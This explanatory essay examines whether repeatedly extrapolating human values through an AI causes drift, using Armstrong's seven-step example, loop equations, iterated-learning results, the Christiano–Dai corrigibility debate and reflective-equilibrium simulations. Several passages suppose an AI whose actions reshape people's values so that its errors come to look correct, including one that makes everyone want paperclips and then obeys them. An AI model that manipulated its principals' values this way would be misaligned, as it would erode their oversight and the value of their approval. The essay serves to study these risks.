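The standard example is Stuart Armstrong's 2013 LessWrong post, *Mahatma Armstrong: CEVed to death*. Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explains why he does not trust the extrapolated volition of humanity, or even his own. He imagines extrapolating himself through seven versions, each of whom changes his values to deal with a worry about them.

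| Version | His worry | His decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | He could care more about other people | Value other humans more |
| 2 | He is still not altruistic enough | Become perfectly altruistic towards humans and care more about animals |
| 3 | He sees no reason why humans should count for more than animals | Value all sentient creatures equally |
| 4 | Sentience has no clear definition | Value all living things |
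| 5 | Viruses blur the line between living and non-living | Value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty |
| 6 | Anything can be beautiful to somebody | Value everything |
| 7 | Animals eat each other and destroy valuable rocks | Destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in stasis |

Armstrong says that version 1 could want to do more for other people and version 7 could still end up intending to kill them all. He argues that you can trust the person you want to be to do the right things, but not to want to be the right person, especially several versions later. He also doesn't think version 7's values gain any credit from having grown out of his own, because under torture he could probably come to accept any values, and those would have grown out of his own too.

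A defender of extrapolation can reply that it differs from torture, because version 1 would choose the path that leads to version 7. Armstrong answers that now he knows where the path leads, he would choose another. But he can't say what he would change. He might give up becoming more altruistic, editing his own motives or learning more, but all of those sounded good at the start.

Several commenters on the post blame the reasoning in the example. A bacterium isn't necessarily as sentient as a dog just because sentience has no sharp boundary. "Valuing everything worthwhile" is circular, and a version who had become more intelligent should notice that. One commenter points out that the sequence mostly widens the circle of those who count as "others", without a stated reason for including anyone. If the reason is that they can suffer, viruses don't belong in the circle.

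These criticisms of the seven steps are fair, and a real extrapolation would make people better at spotting such mistakes. But the general worry remains, because people can spot a bad argument more easily when they read it in a seven-row table than when they already hold the values that make it attractive.

### Why approval of each step is not approval of the path

Suppose people's values lie on a line, and each generation accepts any change of up to one unit. If ten generations each move one unit in the same direction, they end ten units from the start. Every generation approved of its own step, but only the last two of the eleven populations, counting the first, are close enough to the final values to accept them.

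People also judge each step by different values. Those who vote for the seventh step use values that the first six gave them, so ten majorities in a row are much weaker evidence than the same verdict from ten separate groups. Limiting each step to a tenth of a unit only slows the change, since a hundred generations can then cover the same distance.

It is hard to say which step on such a path is the wrong one, just as it is hard to say which grain's removal stops a heap of sand from being a heap. One commenter imagines showing Armstrong's sequence to a young AI as a warning. The AI asks which transition is the first forbidden one, and what general rule forbids it. The human is not clever enough to answer and asks the AI for a little more intelligence. The AI then asks for a rule that shows which upgrades are safe. The other commenters don't settle the question either. One would forbid the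 first step, because "more altruism" is too vague to preserve anybody's values, and another would forbid the last, because it is the only one that is plainly wrong.

### Steps in no particular direction

Values can also drift far in no particular direction. The AI and the population shape each other, so they form one system with a huge number of interacting parts, in which small accidents can have large effects. Human biology currently limits how far culture can drift, because each generation is born with much the same appetites and attachments as the last.

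Gene editing could remove that limit. If one generation came to admire solitude and edited its children to need less company, those children and their own children would still need less company after the fashion passed. People would probably begin with changes that are easier to defend, such as removing genes that contribute to psychopathy or weakening the tendency to see wartime enemies as less than human. But each edit alters the people who decide on the next, and values can change in so many ways that nothing obvious would bring them back.

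The loop equations show how fast this kind of wandering might be. Let the responsiveness, s, be 1 and let a be 0, so that a perfect extrapolation would return people's present values unchanged. Each real run makes a random error, e, and people move towards the mistaken target:

next x = x + m·e

If m is 0.5 and the errors have a typical size of 0.1, each run shifts people by about 0.05 units. Some shifts cancel others, so the average displacement over many possible histories is zero. Their squares cannot cancel, however. After N runs the average squared displacement is N × 0.05², which makes the typical displacement

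0.05 × √N

That is 0.5 units after 100 runs and 5 units after 10,000. At one run per decade, 100 runs take a thousand years and 10,000 take a hundred thousand. Halving the step size quadruples the time needed to reach any given distance but does not limit the distance.

The next table compares random errors with a bias of 0.01, which is a tenth of their size but always points the same way. The last column shows random errors when s is 0.9, so the target moves slightly less than people do.

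| Runs | Random errors, s = 1 | Steady bias alone, s = 1 | Random errors, s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 400 | 1 | 2 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 50 | 0.16 |

After 100 runs, the bias has moved people as far as the random errors have, and after 10,000 runs it has moved them ten times as far. Armstrong's sequence resembles the bias column, since nearly every version widens the circle of concern. A designer should therefore worry more about a slight bias in the extrapolation than about much larger random errors.

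### Whether a wandering population comes back

When more than one value can drift, the chance of returning to the starting point depends on the number of directions in which they can move. The simplest model is a walker on a grid who moves to a randomly chosen neighbouring point at each step. According to MathWorld's *Pólya's Random Walk Constants*, the walker is certain to return to the starting point in one or two dimensions, but the chance falls to 34% in three dimensions, 19% in four and 7% in eight. In eight dimensions, one walker in sixteen returns by immediately reversing the first step, which accounts for most of the 7%. A walker who has moved well away from the start has almost no chance of returning.

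People would presumably be content if their descendants' values returned to roughly the same region, even if not to the exact starting point. For a random walk of many tiny steps in d dimensions, the chance of ever re-entering a region of radius r from a distance R from its centre is (r/R) to the power d − 2. When R is ten times r, that chance is one in ten in three dimensions and one in a hundred million in ten dimensions.

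A one-dimensional random walk is certain to return to its starting point, but that helps little, because it is also certain to cross any given boundary at some point. With steps of exactly 0.05 units in either direction, it takes 400 runs on average to get one unit from the start. People who live while the walk is beyond the boundary gain nothing from its later return.

A population with many values is also likely to lose at least one of them. After 100 runs with s = 1, each value has about a 5% chance of being more than one unit from where it began. If 100 such values move independently, the chance that at least one has moved that far is 99%. The first population would then almost certainly find something to reject in its descendants, even though most of its values had survived.

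### Do values move at random?

The square-root rule holds only if nothing pulls values back, errors stay the same size and one error doesn't affect the next. Even a weak pull violates the first condition. If s is 0.9 instead of 1, the typical displacement never exceeds 0.16 units, and even at 0.99 it levels off at 0.5. Any part of the extrapolation that gives the same answer whatever people currently think, such as the facts about what harms them, provides some pull.

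The errors may also shrink as the AI gets better at understanding people. If each error were 1% smaller than the one before, the typical displacement would stay below 0.36 units however many runs there were. But this limits only the drift caused by misreadings, and values change for other reasons too. A gifted teacher or a popular novel can shift a generation's outlook, and an AI that read that generation perfectly would still report the shift.

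Over the last few centuries, many societies have moved towards wider moral concern and greater equality, which does not look much like a random walk. They did so partly because their circumstances changed. A country cannot easily run an industrial economy on feudal principles, so industrialisation favoured some values over others. A random walk more plausibly describes a future in which an AI can keep any society prosperous, whatever its members believe, and can also edit their biology. Economic pressure and human biology, the two forces that kept values within limits, would then constrain them much less.

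The changes might also end if some generation decided that it had changed enough and told the AI to preserve its values permanently. If the earlier changes had been mostly accidental, those values would be accidental too, and the people who held them would have no way to tell.

### Growth can look like loss

Rejection by the first population is weak evidence that something has gone wrong. Yudkowsky asks us to imagine Americans in 1800 looking at America in 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most of them would recoil from interracial marriage and might wonder whether abolition was a mistake if it led to that. He is certain that something about the distant future would horrify us too, precisely because things will get better, and he doubts that people in the past should have a veto over the future.

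One of Armstrong's commenters makes the same point with an eighteenth-century man who opposes rights for black people because he thinks women would be next. He refuses the first step because he dislikes where it leads, just as Armstrong proposes to do. Another commenter adds that version 1's own values may have implications that would seem absurd to him until he had followed the argument. In population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people, philosophers have proved that every theory must violate at least one strong intuition, so even a flawless reasoner would have to accept something that looked wrong at the outset.

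The first population's shock can be weak evidence that a future is bad. If, to use invented figures, 90% of good futures and 99% of bad ones would shock it, then its shock raises the odds that the future is bad by a factor of only 1.1. Its approval would be much stronger evidence, because a good future would be ten times as likely as a bad one not to shock it.

People who already hold the values of 2000 chose the example of 1800, which weakens it. People at version 7 could tell an equally satisfying story about how narrow-minded version 1 was. But enslaved people in 1800 did not need the values of 2000 to object to slavery, so the later change addressed a complaint that people were already making. Nobody at version 1 was asking for version 7. This difference does not settle every case, since animals and infants can't put their complaints into words, but it is evidence that does not depend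 on the approval of the people whose values prevailed.

Growing up seems a better comparison, because adults have been children too. One commenter describes children who foresee that they will care more about work and less about play, and who look for a way to prevent it. Their mistake seems obvious to an adult. But a second commenter thinks that adults don't really prefer work, and do dull things mainly so that they can go on enjoying the rest of their lives. If so, growing up changes people's methods more than their aims, and is a poor model for a change in what people ultimately care about.

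The thread also includes a discussion of whether it would be permissible, or even required, to create beings with adult intelligence and the preferences of children, a question that researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute had already discussed. If such a being could understand everything an adult does and still prefer to play, then what we call maturity comes partly from biology and habit, and more knowledge alone would not produce it.

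### Who gets to judge

The first population has no obvious right to judge the others. Yudkowsky holds that an AI's programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and the people who happen to be alive when the AI arrives have little more claim to one. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* imagines that the Ancient Greeks had built such an AI and asks how they could have avoided dooming later generations. Even if they suspected they were wrong about some things, they could not simply have told the AI to do what is right, because it would have needed a question it could compute. A modern team that gave its AI a quick definition of "liberal democratic values" would face the same problem, since they would probably want to change the wording after a little more discussion.

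Yudkowsky imagines terrorists from al-Qaeda who are building a superintelligence and sincerely fear that their own values might be mistaken. He would advise them to extrapolate everyone's wishes, and above all not to check whether the result was a triumph for Islam. He thinks the terrorists would give him similar advice about his own values, and that he should follow it.

That is a strong argument against letting the first generation insist on its favourite outcome, but it doesn't show that the last generation has more authority than the first. Later people approve of their values partly because the loop produced those values. Standing aside is also a decision, as Yudkowsky accepts when he writes about programmers who hand their choices to humanity. He expects that the system humanity chose to replace the initial one would have a bill of rights, perhaps one that bound people forever, even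 if they later changed their minds. He refuses to write it himself because he thinks he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong.

### Should ultimate aims change at all?

One could instead prevent drift by fixing people's ultimate aims in the first run. A man might want everyone to be happy but believe that members of another race are less than human. If he gets to know some of them, discovers that he was wrong and starts to care about their happiness, his behaviour changes completely without any change in his aim.

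On this view, all real moral progress is like that. No fact about the world can by itself settle what people should want for its own sake, so learning never justifies a change in ultimate aims. Such changes come from accident or pressure, and anyone who holds an aim has a reason to prevent it from changing. The AI should therefore identify people's ultimate aims once and then re-run the extrapolation only to find better ways of achieving them. If moral facts exist and well-informed people can't help being moved by them, people will converge anyway and there is little to fear from drift.

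In the equations, this sets s to 0 for ultimate aims. The loop factor becomes 1 − m, so random shifts in people's aims fade instead of accumulating. But any mistake in the first reading of those aims becomes permanent.

Making that first reading is hard, because people's aims are not already sorted into those they hold for their own sake and those that serve other aims. One method is to keep asking why someone wants a thing until they reply that they just do. People drink to stop being thirsty, which they want for its own sake, but many would happily take a safe drug that abolished thirst altogether. People already pay for drugs that reduce their hunger, because they want to live longer or look better. Many religious believers want to become better believers, and not only to escape punishment, so one of their deepest aims is to change their other aims. A commenter on Armstrong's post regards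 developing one's own values as an essential part of being a person that nobody can entirely hand over to a machine. A rule that froze everybody's aims would frustrate this aim, but making an exception for it would allow drift again.

The distinction between drift and learning doesn't settle Armstrong's sequence either. When version 3 decides that animals matter as much as humans, he may have drifted to a new aim, or he may have learned that what he cared about in humans was their capacity to suffer, which animals share. Version 1 might not know which is true of him.

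### Tests for telling growth from drift

The most natural test is whether the later version can persuade the earlier one. One of Armstrong's commenters suggests simulating an argument between version 1 and version 7. If version 7 convinces version 1, the later values count as version 1's own. If version 1 agrees with version 4 but not with version 7, the extrapolation stops at the last version who can convince him.

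Other commenters soon objected that version 7 might win by hypnosis or manipulation, and that his society might consider hypnosis an ethical way to talk to simpler minds. Banning methods that version 1 would call unfair if he knew all the facts does not solve the problem, because somebody has to choose which facts he hears. Choosing the morally relevant ones requires much of the knowledge that the extrapolation was meant to supply. Even true information can change someone's values in different directions. A hundred heartwarming stories might make them care more about strangers, and a hundred stories of cruelty might make them care less.

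A loose test lets through whatever a superhuman debater wants, but a test can also be too strict and block some growth. One proposal is to let the two versions exchange only bare conditional statements with probabilities attached, which would leave little room for manipulation. But its author doubts that many racists would give up their racism this way.

Repeated runs have a further problem. Suppose fair argument can bring people to accept values up to three units from their own. If the first population is always the judge, the values can never get more than three units from where they started, but if each new population judges the next, they can move three units every run, which is faster than before. The first population therefore has to remain the judge, and a century later it will exist only as records and simulations.

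Another commenter would have the AI treat each change of values as an action with consequences, and reject it if people would dislike anything it eventually leads to. In the example with ten generations, people who could see three steps ahead and accepted one unit of change in total would limit each step to a third of a unit. Ten generations would then move 3.3 units instead of 10. With perfect foresight, the first generation would never let the total exceed one unit. The commenter admits that under this rule a committed racist would stay racist. The rule also depends on long-range forecasts, which may be wrong, and even a correct forecast could block a good change, as it did for the man who foresaw women's rights and disliked the prospect. As a compromise, the commenter suggests allowing two or three steps from people's present values, with the option of changing the limit later. That option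 is a weakness, because people who have taken three steps may well vote for three more.

Yudkowsky considers appointing a Last Judge, someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. In one example, the judge sees a world that lets infants develop into minds quite unlike human adults. Their parents are weeping, and the philosophers have sophisticated reasons why it is right. He says if he wrote ten such questions, he would not get ten correct answers. A judge from the first population might stop the AI merely out of culture shock, while a judge from the latest generation would see only one more small step.

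A judge who can ask for another attempt also gains some control over the result. Yudkowsky suggests about three attempts, which limits this control to a choice between three outcomes. If there is a judge at every run, these choices multiply, so three outcomes at each of ten runs allow a choice between 59,049 possible histories.

The remaining proposal is to extrapolate many times with small differences, such as the order in which people hear the arguments, and keep only what nearly every version agrees on. The commenter who suggests something like this expects the versions to agree easily on ending involuntary death, and less clearly on the treatment of simpler animals. This is a good way to detect random drift. If 100 simulated histories each wander by 0.5 units in unrelated directions, their average is typically 0.05 units off.

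Comparing histories cannot detect a bias that they all share. If the same bias shifted all 100 histories by 0.5 units, they would still agree closely, but their average would be off by 0.5 units. In the same thread, one commenter says that if ten trillion moral starting points led to only a thousand endpoints, the process would clearly be flawed. Another replies that there may be far fewer good endpoints than starting points. Counting the endpoints does not show which commenter is right.

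## Whether a later run corrects an earlier error or builds on it

The AI's next reading of real people may still reveal a bias that every simulated history shares. Whether it does depends on how much evidence of the error survives until then, and the AI will have been acting on the error for years by that point.

### Errors that leave evidence and errors that remove it

Suppose that in the first run the AI wrongly believes a new building material is harmless. It concludes that informed people would want the material in their homes, and uses it everywhere. Twenty years later, hospitals are full of people whose lungs it has damaged. The next run will account for this harm and reach a different conclusion, whatever has happened to people's values in the meantime.

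A poor sample also leaves evidence, but the evidence may not last. If the first run took too little account of nomadic herders, the AI can ask them in the second run and find that they want things it had not expected. But suppose the AI has meanwhile settled everyone in cities, because that was what the people in its sample seemed to want. Two generations later, the herders' grandchildren give the same answers as their neighbours, and even a perfect sample would not reveal what the first run left out.

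A flawed method is harder to notice, because the next run uses it too. For example, a method that judges how strongly people hold a value by how emotionally they talk about it will underrate the values of reserved people in every run. The results will agree with one another, and a designer could easily mistake that agreement for confirmation. The sacrifices reserved people make for what they care about are evidence of the flaw, but a designer would need a different method to find that evidence.

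Some errors become true because acting on them changes people's values. Suppose the AI wrongly concludes that people would care little about privacy if they thought it through, and designs homes and schools accordingly. Children who grow up under constant observation may not mind it. In the next run, the AI then correctly finds that these people do not value privacy. The gap between the target and people's values, which might have revealed the mistake, has closed because their values have changed.

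An error in the rules for changing the rules can also persist, even when it is easy to see. Yudkowsky's first rules about agreement had this problem, so he withdrew them.

### What a constant bias does

The loop equations show how large an uncorrected error can become. Suppose that a flaw in the method adds 0.1 to every target:

v = a + 0.1 + s·x

The fixed point moves from a/(1 − s) to (a + 0.1)/(1 − s), so the lasting error is

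0.1 / (1 − s)

The table shows how far the bias has moved people's values after different numbers of runs, with an influence share, m, of 0.5.

| Responsiveness, s | Run 1 | Run 10 | Run 100 | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 5.00 | No limit |

When s is 0, the target ignores people's present values, so the error never exceeds the bias. When s is 0.9, the AI reads people who have already moved because of the bias, passes nine tenths of that movement on to the next target, and adds the bias of 0.1 again. If people adopted each target completely, the successive contributions would be 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, which add up to 1.0. When s is 1, the AI passes on all of the movement each time, and the error grows for as long as the runs continue.

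The influence share, m, affects only how fast people move. With m at 0.05 instead of 0.5 and s at 0.9, people would have moved by 0.05 after ten runs and 0.39 after a hundred, but they would still be approaching 1.0. All four loops in the table look the same after the first run, so a designer cannot tell from one re-run whether an error will stay small or grow tenfold.

Unlike a constant bias, a single mistake shrinks over time if later runs are accurate. If one run is off by 0.1, each later run multiplies the remaining deviation by the loop factor, k. With m = 0.5, the deviation halves at every run if s is 0. If s is 0.9, k is 0.95 and the deviation takes between 13 and 14 runs to halve. With a run every ten years, half of the deviation would remain more than a century later.

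The method could also use the wrong value for s, which sets how strongly the target responds to people. If a is 2 and s should be 0.9, the fixed point should be 20. If the method uses 0.92 instead, the fixed point is 2/0.08, or 25. An error of about 2% in s moves the fixed point by 25%, because the fixed point depends on the small difference between s and 1.

Making s small limits how far an error can grow, but if s is very small, the people the AI serves have little influence on the next target, even when they object to its mistakes. A large s lets people correct the AI, but the AI's past influence on them then also counts as evidence of what they want.

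Averaging works much better when the AI has not yet affected anyone. Suppose 100 teams independently extrapolate the values of the same population before the AI acts, and each result is typically off by 0.1 in a random direction. The average will typically be off by 0.1/√100, or 0.01. In the earlier example of drift, random errors of the same size over 100 successive runs typically left people 0.5 away from where they began. A designer who can run 100 extrapolations will therefore get a much more accurate result by running them all before the AI acts than by running one per decade. As with simulated histories, averaging would not remove a bias that all the teams shared.

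### When each learner learns from the last

A more general version of this problem appears in research on how languages change. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, study a chain of people in which each person learns a language from the previous person. The first learner hears some sentences, infers which language they come from, and produces new sentences for the second learner, who does the same for the third.

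The learners use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs on evidence. Before hearing anything, a learner gives each possible language h a prior probability P(h). After hearing data d, the learner calculates each language's posterior probability P(h|d), which combines the prior with how well that language explains the data. The learner then picks a language at random according to the posteriors, so a language with a posterior of 70% has a 70% chance of being picked.

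Griffiths and Kalish prove that as the chain gets longer, the probability that a learner speaks a given language approaches its prior probability, whatever the first person spoke. If a speaker's language is already distributed according to the prior, the next learner's language will be too. The chance that the learner picks language h is the sum of P(h|d)P(d) over all possible data, where P(d) is the overall chance of each set of data, and this sum equals P(h). If the chain starts from any other distribution, the first data directly influence only the first learner, but the prior influences every learner.

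Their example has two languages that share one word, "Gavagai!", but apply it to different sets of objects. Suppose the languages match on half of the objects, speakers make mistakes 5% of the time, and learners give the first language a prior probability of 60%. Each learner sees one object and hears whether the previous speaker calls it "Gavagai!". If the first person speaks the second language, the next three learners have a 36%, 50% and 56% chance of choosing the first language. If the first person speaks the first language, the chances are 76%, 66% and 63%, so both chains are approaching the prior of 60%.

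Giving learners more data slows this process but does not change where it ends. If learners instead always choose the language with the highest posterior probability, the first language in the same example ends up with a 95% share. Griffiths and Kalish's formula gives the same share for any prior between just over 50% and 95%, so a very slight initial preference can come to dominate. An AI that acts on its single best guess about human values would resemble these learners more than the ones who choose at random.

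### Applying the result to repeated runs

An AI also needs assumptions before it can extrapolate anyone's values. For example, it needs some idea of how people reason, which of their statements to take seriously and what kinds of things a person might want. Suppose that it expects human values to lie at μ and gives this expectation a small weight, w, compared with what it reads from people:

v = w·μ + (1 − w)·x

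This is the straight-line rule again, with a = w·μ and s = 1 − w, so the fixed point is w·μ/w = μ. People's values end up at μ, the AI's initial expectation, however little weight the AI gives it.

Suppose people start at 30, the AI expects 20, and w is 0.05. The first target is 29.5, which looks like a faithful reading of what people want. With m = 0.5, people move halfway there, to 29.75. The gap between people's values and the AI's expectation then halves about every 27 runs. If better surveys let the AI reduce w to 0.005, halving the gap takes about 277 runs, but people's values still approach 20.

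The expectation has so much influence because the AI applies it again at every run, to people who already reflect its earlier applications. An AI that kept its first readings and correctly accounted for its own influence would not count the same assumption repeatedly. The learners in the chain cannot do this because each hears only the previous speaker.

Griffiths and Kalish's proof also requires every learner to have the same prior and way of learning, and to know how speakers produce their data. Any language must also be able to change into any other. If two languages have nothing in common and speakers never make mistakes, the first language lasts forever. Something similar could happen with values if a first target led the AI to remove every trace of the alternatives. People would then stay at the first target, and the AI's prior would no longer matter.

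The proof extends to large populations if each learner learns from one randomly chosen person and all languages spread equally easily. It does not carry over unchanged if learners learn from several people at once, as an AI reading a whole population would. The end point also changes if information keeps coming in from outside the chain. For example, when the things people talk about influence how they talk, languages come to reflect the structure of the world as well as the learners' priors.

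For values, the outside influence could be human biology or the everyday experience of pain, friendship and boredom. Suppose that it pulls people towards a point h, closing a fraction c of the gap between two runs. The fixed point becomes

(m·w·μ + c·h) / (m·w + c)

With m = 0.5, w = 0.05, μ = 20 and h = 30, even a pull of 2.5% per run toward h keeps people at 25, halfway between μ and h. A pull of 10% keeps them at 28. The formula does not include the values people held before the first run. In this model, the long-run result depends on the AI's assumptions and on whatever still affects people independently of the AI.

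That result is not necessarily bad, since people would end up with wise values if the AI's assumptions were wise. But designers usually defend an extrapolation by citing how carefully the AI reads people, and over many runs the accuracy of those readings matters less than the assumptions behind them.

### The dispute over self-correction

Some researchers expect an AI to correct its own errors if it starts out close enough to the right values. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues this for "corrigible" AI, meaning AI that is open to correction by its overseers. An ordinary agent with a slightly distorted copy of its overseers' preferences would build successors with the same distortion or a worse one. A corrigible agent would want its successors to share the overseers' real preferences, even if it did not yet know exactly what those were, because it would know that the overseers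 want it to understand those preferences better. Many imperfect starting points would therefore lead to the same good result, and Christiano calls this set of starting points a broad "basin of attraction".

Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, replies that the overseers may be wrong about their own values, if people can be wrong about such things. A corrigible AI learns what its overseers want, errors included, so the overseers and the AI together behave like one agent with distorted values. Nothing in Christiano's argument explains why this combined agent would improve. It would do so only if there were another broad basin around the overseers' true values.

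Dai adds that this second basin, if it exists, weakens the case for preferring corrigible AI. One of the main advantages of corrigible AI was that its designers did not need to specify human values exactly. If slightly wrong values tend to correct themselves, designers who try to teach an AI human values directly do not need to be exact either.

Dai gives several examples of distortion. People may give too much weight to a current religion or ideology. They may have bad habits for handling disagreement, such as avoiding arguments against their moral beliefs, punishing people who hold different ones, admiring certainty, and choosing advisers who agree with them. They may also not know which new experiences, self-modifications or AI companions are safe.

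These distortions differ in how easily a later run could correct them. Someone with a mistaken ideology may abandon it before the next run if they still listen to critics, but if they have stopped listening, they will probably keep both the ideology and the habit of ignoring critics that protects it. People who misjudge a dangerous new experience may learn from it if they survive, unless it has destroyed their wish to stop.

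One commenter on Dai's post guesses that the basin is very thick along some dimensions and very thin along others. In this view, a system that keeps looking for mistakes in its own reasoning can improve if it starts close enough to good reasoning, because it then removes mistakes faster than it adds them. Broad principles of learning are harder to get wrong than particular moral questions, and people can test them by seeing which work in practice.

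A small invented model shows how such a basin could have an edge. Suppose that people hold E moral errors and every run adds two more. Each run also removes a fraction of the existing errors, but this fraction falls as errors accumulate, because some errors make people worse at noticing others:

next E = E − (0.4 − 0.01·E)·E + 2

The number of errors stays constant at about 6 or about 34. If people start with 30 errors, the first run removes 3 and adds 2, and later runs bring the total down towards 6. If they start with 36, the first run removes only 1.4 and adds 2, and the total keeps growing. If errors did not affect people's ability to notice other errors, each run would remove 40% of them and the total would settle at 5 from any starting point. The range of starting points from which the total settles is therefore wide for ordinary moral mistakes and narrow for mistakes that weaken criticism.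 The narrow range disappears if each run adds more than four new errors, which might happen if the AI changed people's lives faster than they could learn to cope.

Dai doubts that humanity will be careful enough. He generously estimates that three people work full-time on how AI risk relates to doing philosophy well or to people's preferences about their own preferences. Another commenter replies that mistaken values are a catastrophe only if they become permanent, and that a corrigible AI is designed to avoid making them permanent. Dai answers that overseers with bad habits of thought could make their mistakes permanent anyway. If an AI had instead learned their values directly, people might at least be able to inspect what it had learned and notice the bad habits.

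The dispute matters when deciding whether to run the extrapolation again, because each re-run is likely to improve the result if there is a broad basin around good values, but is another opportunity to move further away if there isn't. A third commenter questions whether the dispute matters in practice, since researchers want the AI's values to be as close to human ones as possible in either case, and this may be true of the first run.

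*Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* presents a more optimistic argument. It lists three conditions under which an AI that starts near human values would converge on them:

- The AI must be willing to change its own goals, and must not judge each proposed change by its present goals, which would always count against it.
- It must care what people want.
- Its successive changes must add up to progress, without carrying it out of the basin before it arrives.

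The essay defines the destination much as Yudkowsky does. These conditions seem reasonable for an AI that studies people without affecting them. In a loop, where the AI does affect them, it could satisfy the first two conditions perfectly and still have no reliable way to check the third, because the people it measures its progress against have been changing too. It could end up agreeing with people mainly because they had moved toward it, as happened with the assistants that met their simulated users halfway.

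### More than one place to stop

Even a self-correcting process may have several possible end points. One of Dai's commenters describes an AI and a society that influence each other over many generations, while the society also has its own fashions. The commenter would be astonished if this process had only one stable outcome, even if the AI never deceived or unfairly manipulated anyone. People living in any stable outcome would be satisfied with it, because otherwise they would ask the AI to change it. In an extreme case, an AI could make everyone say they want as many paperclips as possible and then faithfully obey them.

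The commenter suggests choosing between possible futures by asking whether the people in them could still survive as hunter-gatherers and rebuild civilisation from there. People who spent their lives stimulating the pleasure centres of their brains would fail this test, however satisfied they felt. The test has the advantage of not relying on anyone's approval, but it detects only damage to people's abilities, so a society that kept slaves could easily pass it. The commenter would use it only as an occasional tie-breaker.

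In 2004, Yudkowsky wrote that different acceptable ways of defining volition might lead to different "self-consistent attractors", each best by its own standard, or might all lead to essentially the same place. He suggested that the AI could survey the possible starting and final methods, extrapolate what humane philosophers would think of them, and see whether one clearly stood out. If none did, he was willing to accept any of them, as long as it gave people a good place to live. He added that the outcome might depend on the programmers' choices, or on chance events such as a bird singing outside their window.

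Accepting several good outcomes is reasonable, but self-consistency does not make an outcome good. The paperclip society is self-consistent too.

### What simulations of reflective equilibrium find

Reflective equilibrium, a method in philosophy, raises a smaller version of this problem that researchers can study by computer. To reach a justified view, a person adjusts their general principles and particular judgements to each other until the two agree. For example, someone might accept the principle that we should always save as many lives as possible, but also judge it wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. They must then give up the principle, the judgement or both. Critics have long objected that different people could complete this process and still disagree.

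Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into a program. A simulated person begins with a set of commitments, which are sentences they accept, and can choose a theory, which is a set of principles that imply other sentences. The program scores each combination of commitments and theory on three qualities:

- Account measures how closely the theory's consequences match the commitments.
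- Systematicity is high when a few principles have many consequences.
- Faithfulness measures how many of the person's first commitments remain.

The program adds these up with fixed weights. It finds the theory that scores best with the current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. It always stops because there are finitely many combinations and no step lowers the score.

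The main example has seven sentences and their negations. Sentence 1 implies sentences 3, 4 and 5 and contradicts 6. Sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and contradicts 4. A person who starts out accepting 2, 3, 4 and 5 has contradictory views. The best-scoring result drops sentence 2 and uses sentence 1 as the only principle, which accounts for the person's other beliefs.

This is a form of error correction, but the program drops sentence 2 because it fits badly with the person's other views, without checking whether it is true. Someone in a slave-holding society might have one conviction that slavery is wrong and many others that support slavery, and the program could drop the right one in the same way.

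A person who starts by accepting sentences 3 to 7 has two equally good end points, a theory based on sentence 1 and a contradictory theory based on sentence 2. A random choice during the process decides between them. If the person instead starts by rejecting sentence 6, there is only one best end point. A small difference in starting commitments can therefore remove a tie, and where there is a tie, a random choice can have a lasting effect on which theory the person accepts.

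Beisbart and colleagues also ran the program from 500 random starting points, and 95% of the runs stopped at a combination with the highest possible score. In another 500 runs with randomly varied weights, 88% did. The remaining runs got stuck at a combination that neither step could improve on its own, although a better one existed.

Later simulations with the same model tested whether people with different starting commitments end up with the same views. They used 13,000 randomly generated networks of seven sentences, each with two random sets of starting commitments, one for each person. In 2,444 of these pairs, each person reached exactly one full equilibrium, meaning a combination of theory and commitments with the highest possible score, in which the theory implied all of the commitments and nothing else. The two people reached the same one in 648 cases, or about 27%. Among all the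 pairs in which both people reached at least one full equilibrium, the method raised the proportion with logically compatible views from 7% to 31%, but some pairs that started with compatible views finished with incompatible ones.

Another set of simulations tried every possible starting point in 30 such networks. In a typical network, about 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but they reached only 22 different end points. Despite this large reduction, every sentence in all 30 networks was accepted at some end point and denied at another, so the method did not produce agreement on any question.

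Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, found even less agreement with a different design. Their simulated people consider cases one at a time. Each case is a list of features that are present or absent, and each person's rule consists of a central case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. When the rule conflicts with an intuition about a new case, the person can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the rule or change the limit. They never reconsider a case they have decided.

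Ten simulated people who started with different rules reached, on average, nearly ten different equilibria. Giving them more intuitions made them diverge further, because each conflict gave them another chance to choose differently. They tended to agree only when they started with the same rule, considered the cases in the same order, ranked the features the same way, had the same number of intuitions and resolved conflicts by the same strategy. Baumgaertner and Lassiter consider this combination implausible in real life. They suspect that when real communities agree, they do so largely because their members talk to each other, which the simulated people could not do.

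Beisbart and colleagues' program can examine every sentence and revise any commitment. It always measures faithfulness against the person's first commitments, so an early mistake never becomes the new standard. In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's design, people meet new cases over time and have to live with their earlier decisions. An AI that acts between runs puts a population in a position more like theirs.

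Both models are also tiny compared with a human value system. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested four versions of Beisbart and colleagues' model under many conditions and found that none was best in every respect. The versions that change only one sentence at a time are the most practical for larger problems, but they stopped at the best available result less often as the number of sentences grew from 12 to 18. A reconstruction of one famous article about the trolley problem needs 25 sentences, which allow about 850 billion sets of commitments.

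The model also shows why agreement between successive runs can be misleading. Suppose a person has reached one of the 22 full equilibria, and a second run starts from their new commitments. The theory that scored best with those commitments still does, and the commitments match both the theory and the new starting point perfectly, so nothing changes unless another theory ties with it. A second run would therefore return whichever of the 22 results the first run reached, even though some of them contradict each other. To find out how much the answer depends on where people started, designers would have to begin again from different commitments. They can do this with simulated people, but not with a population that has already lived under the first target.

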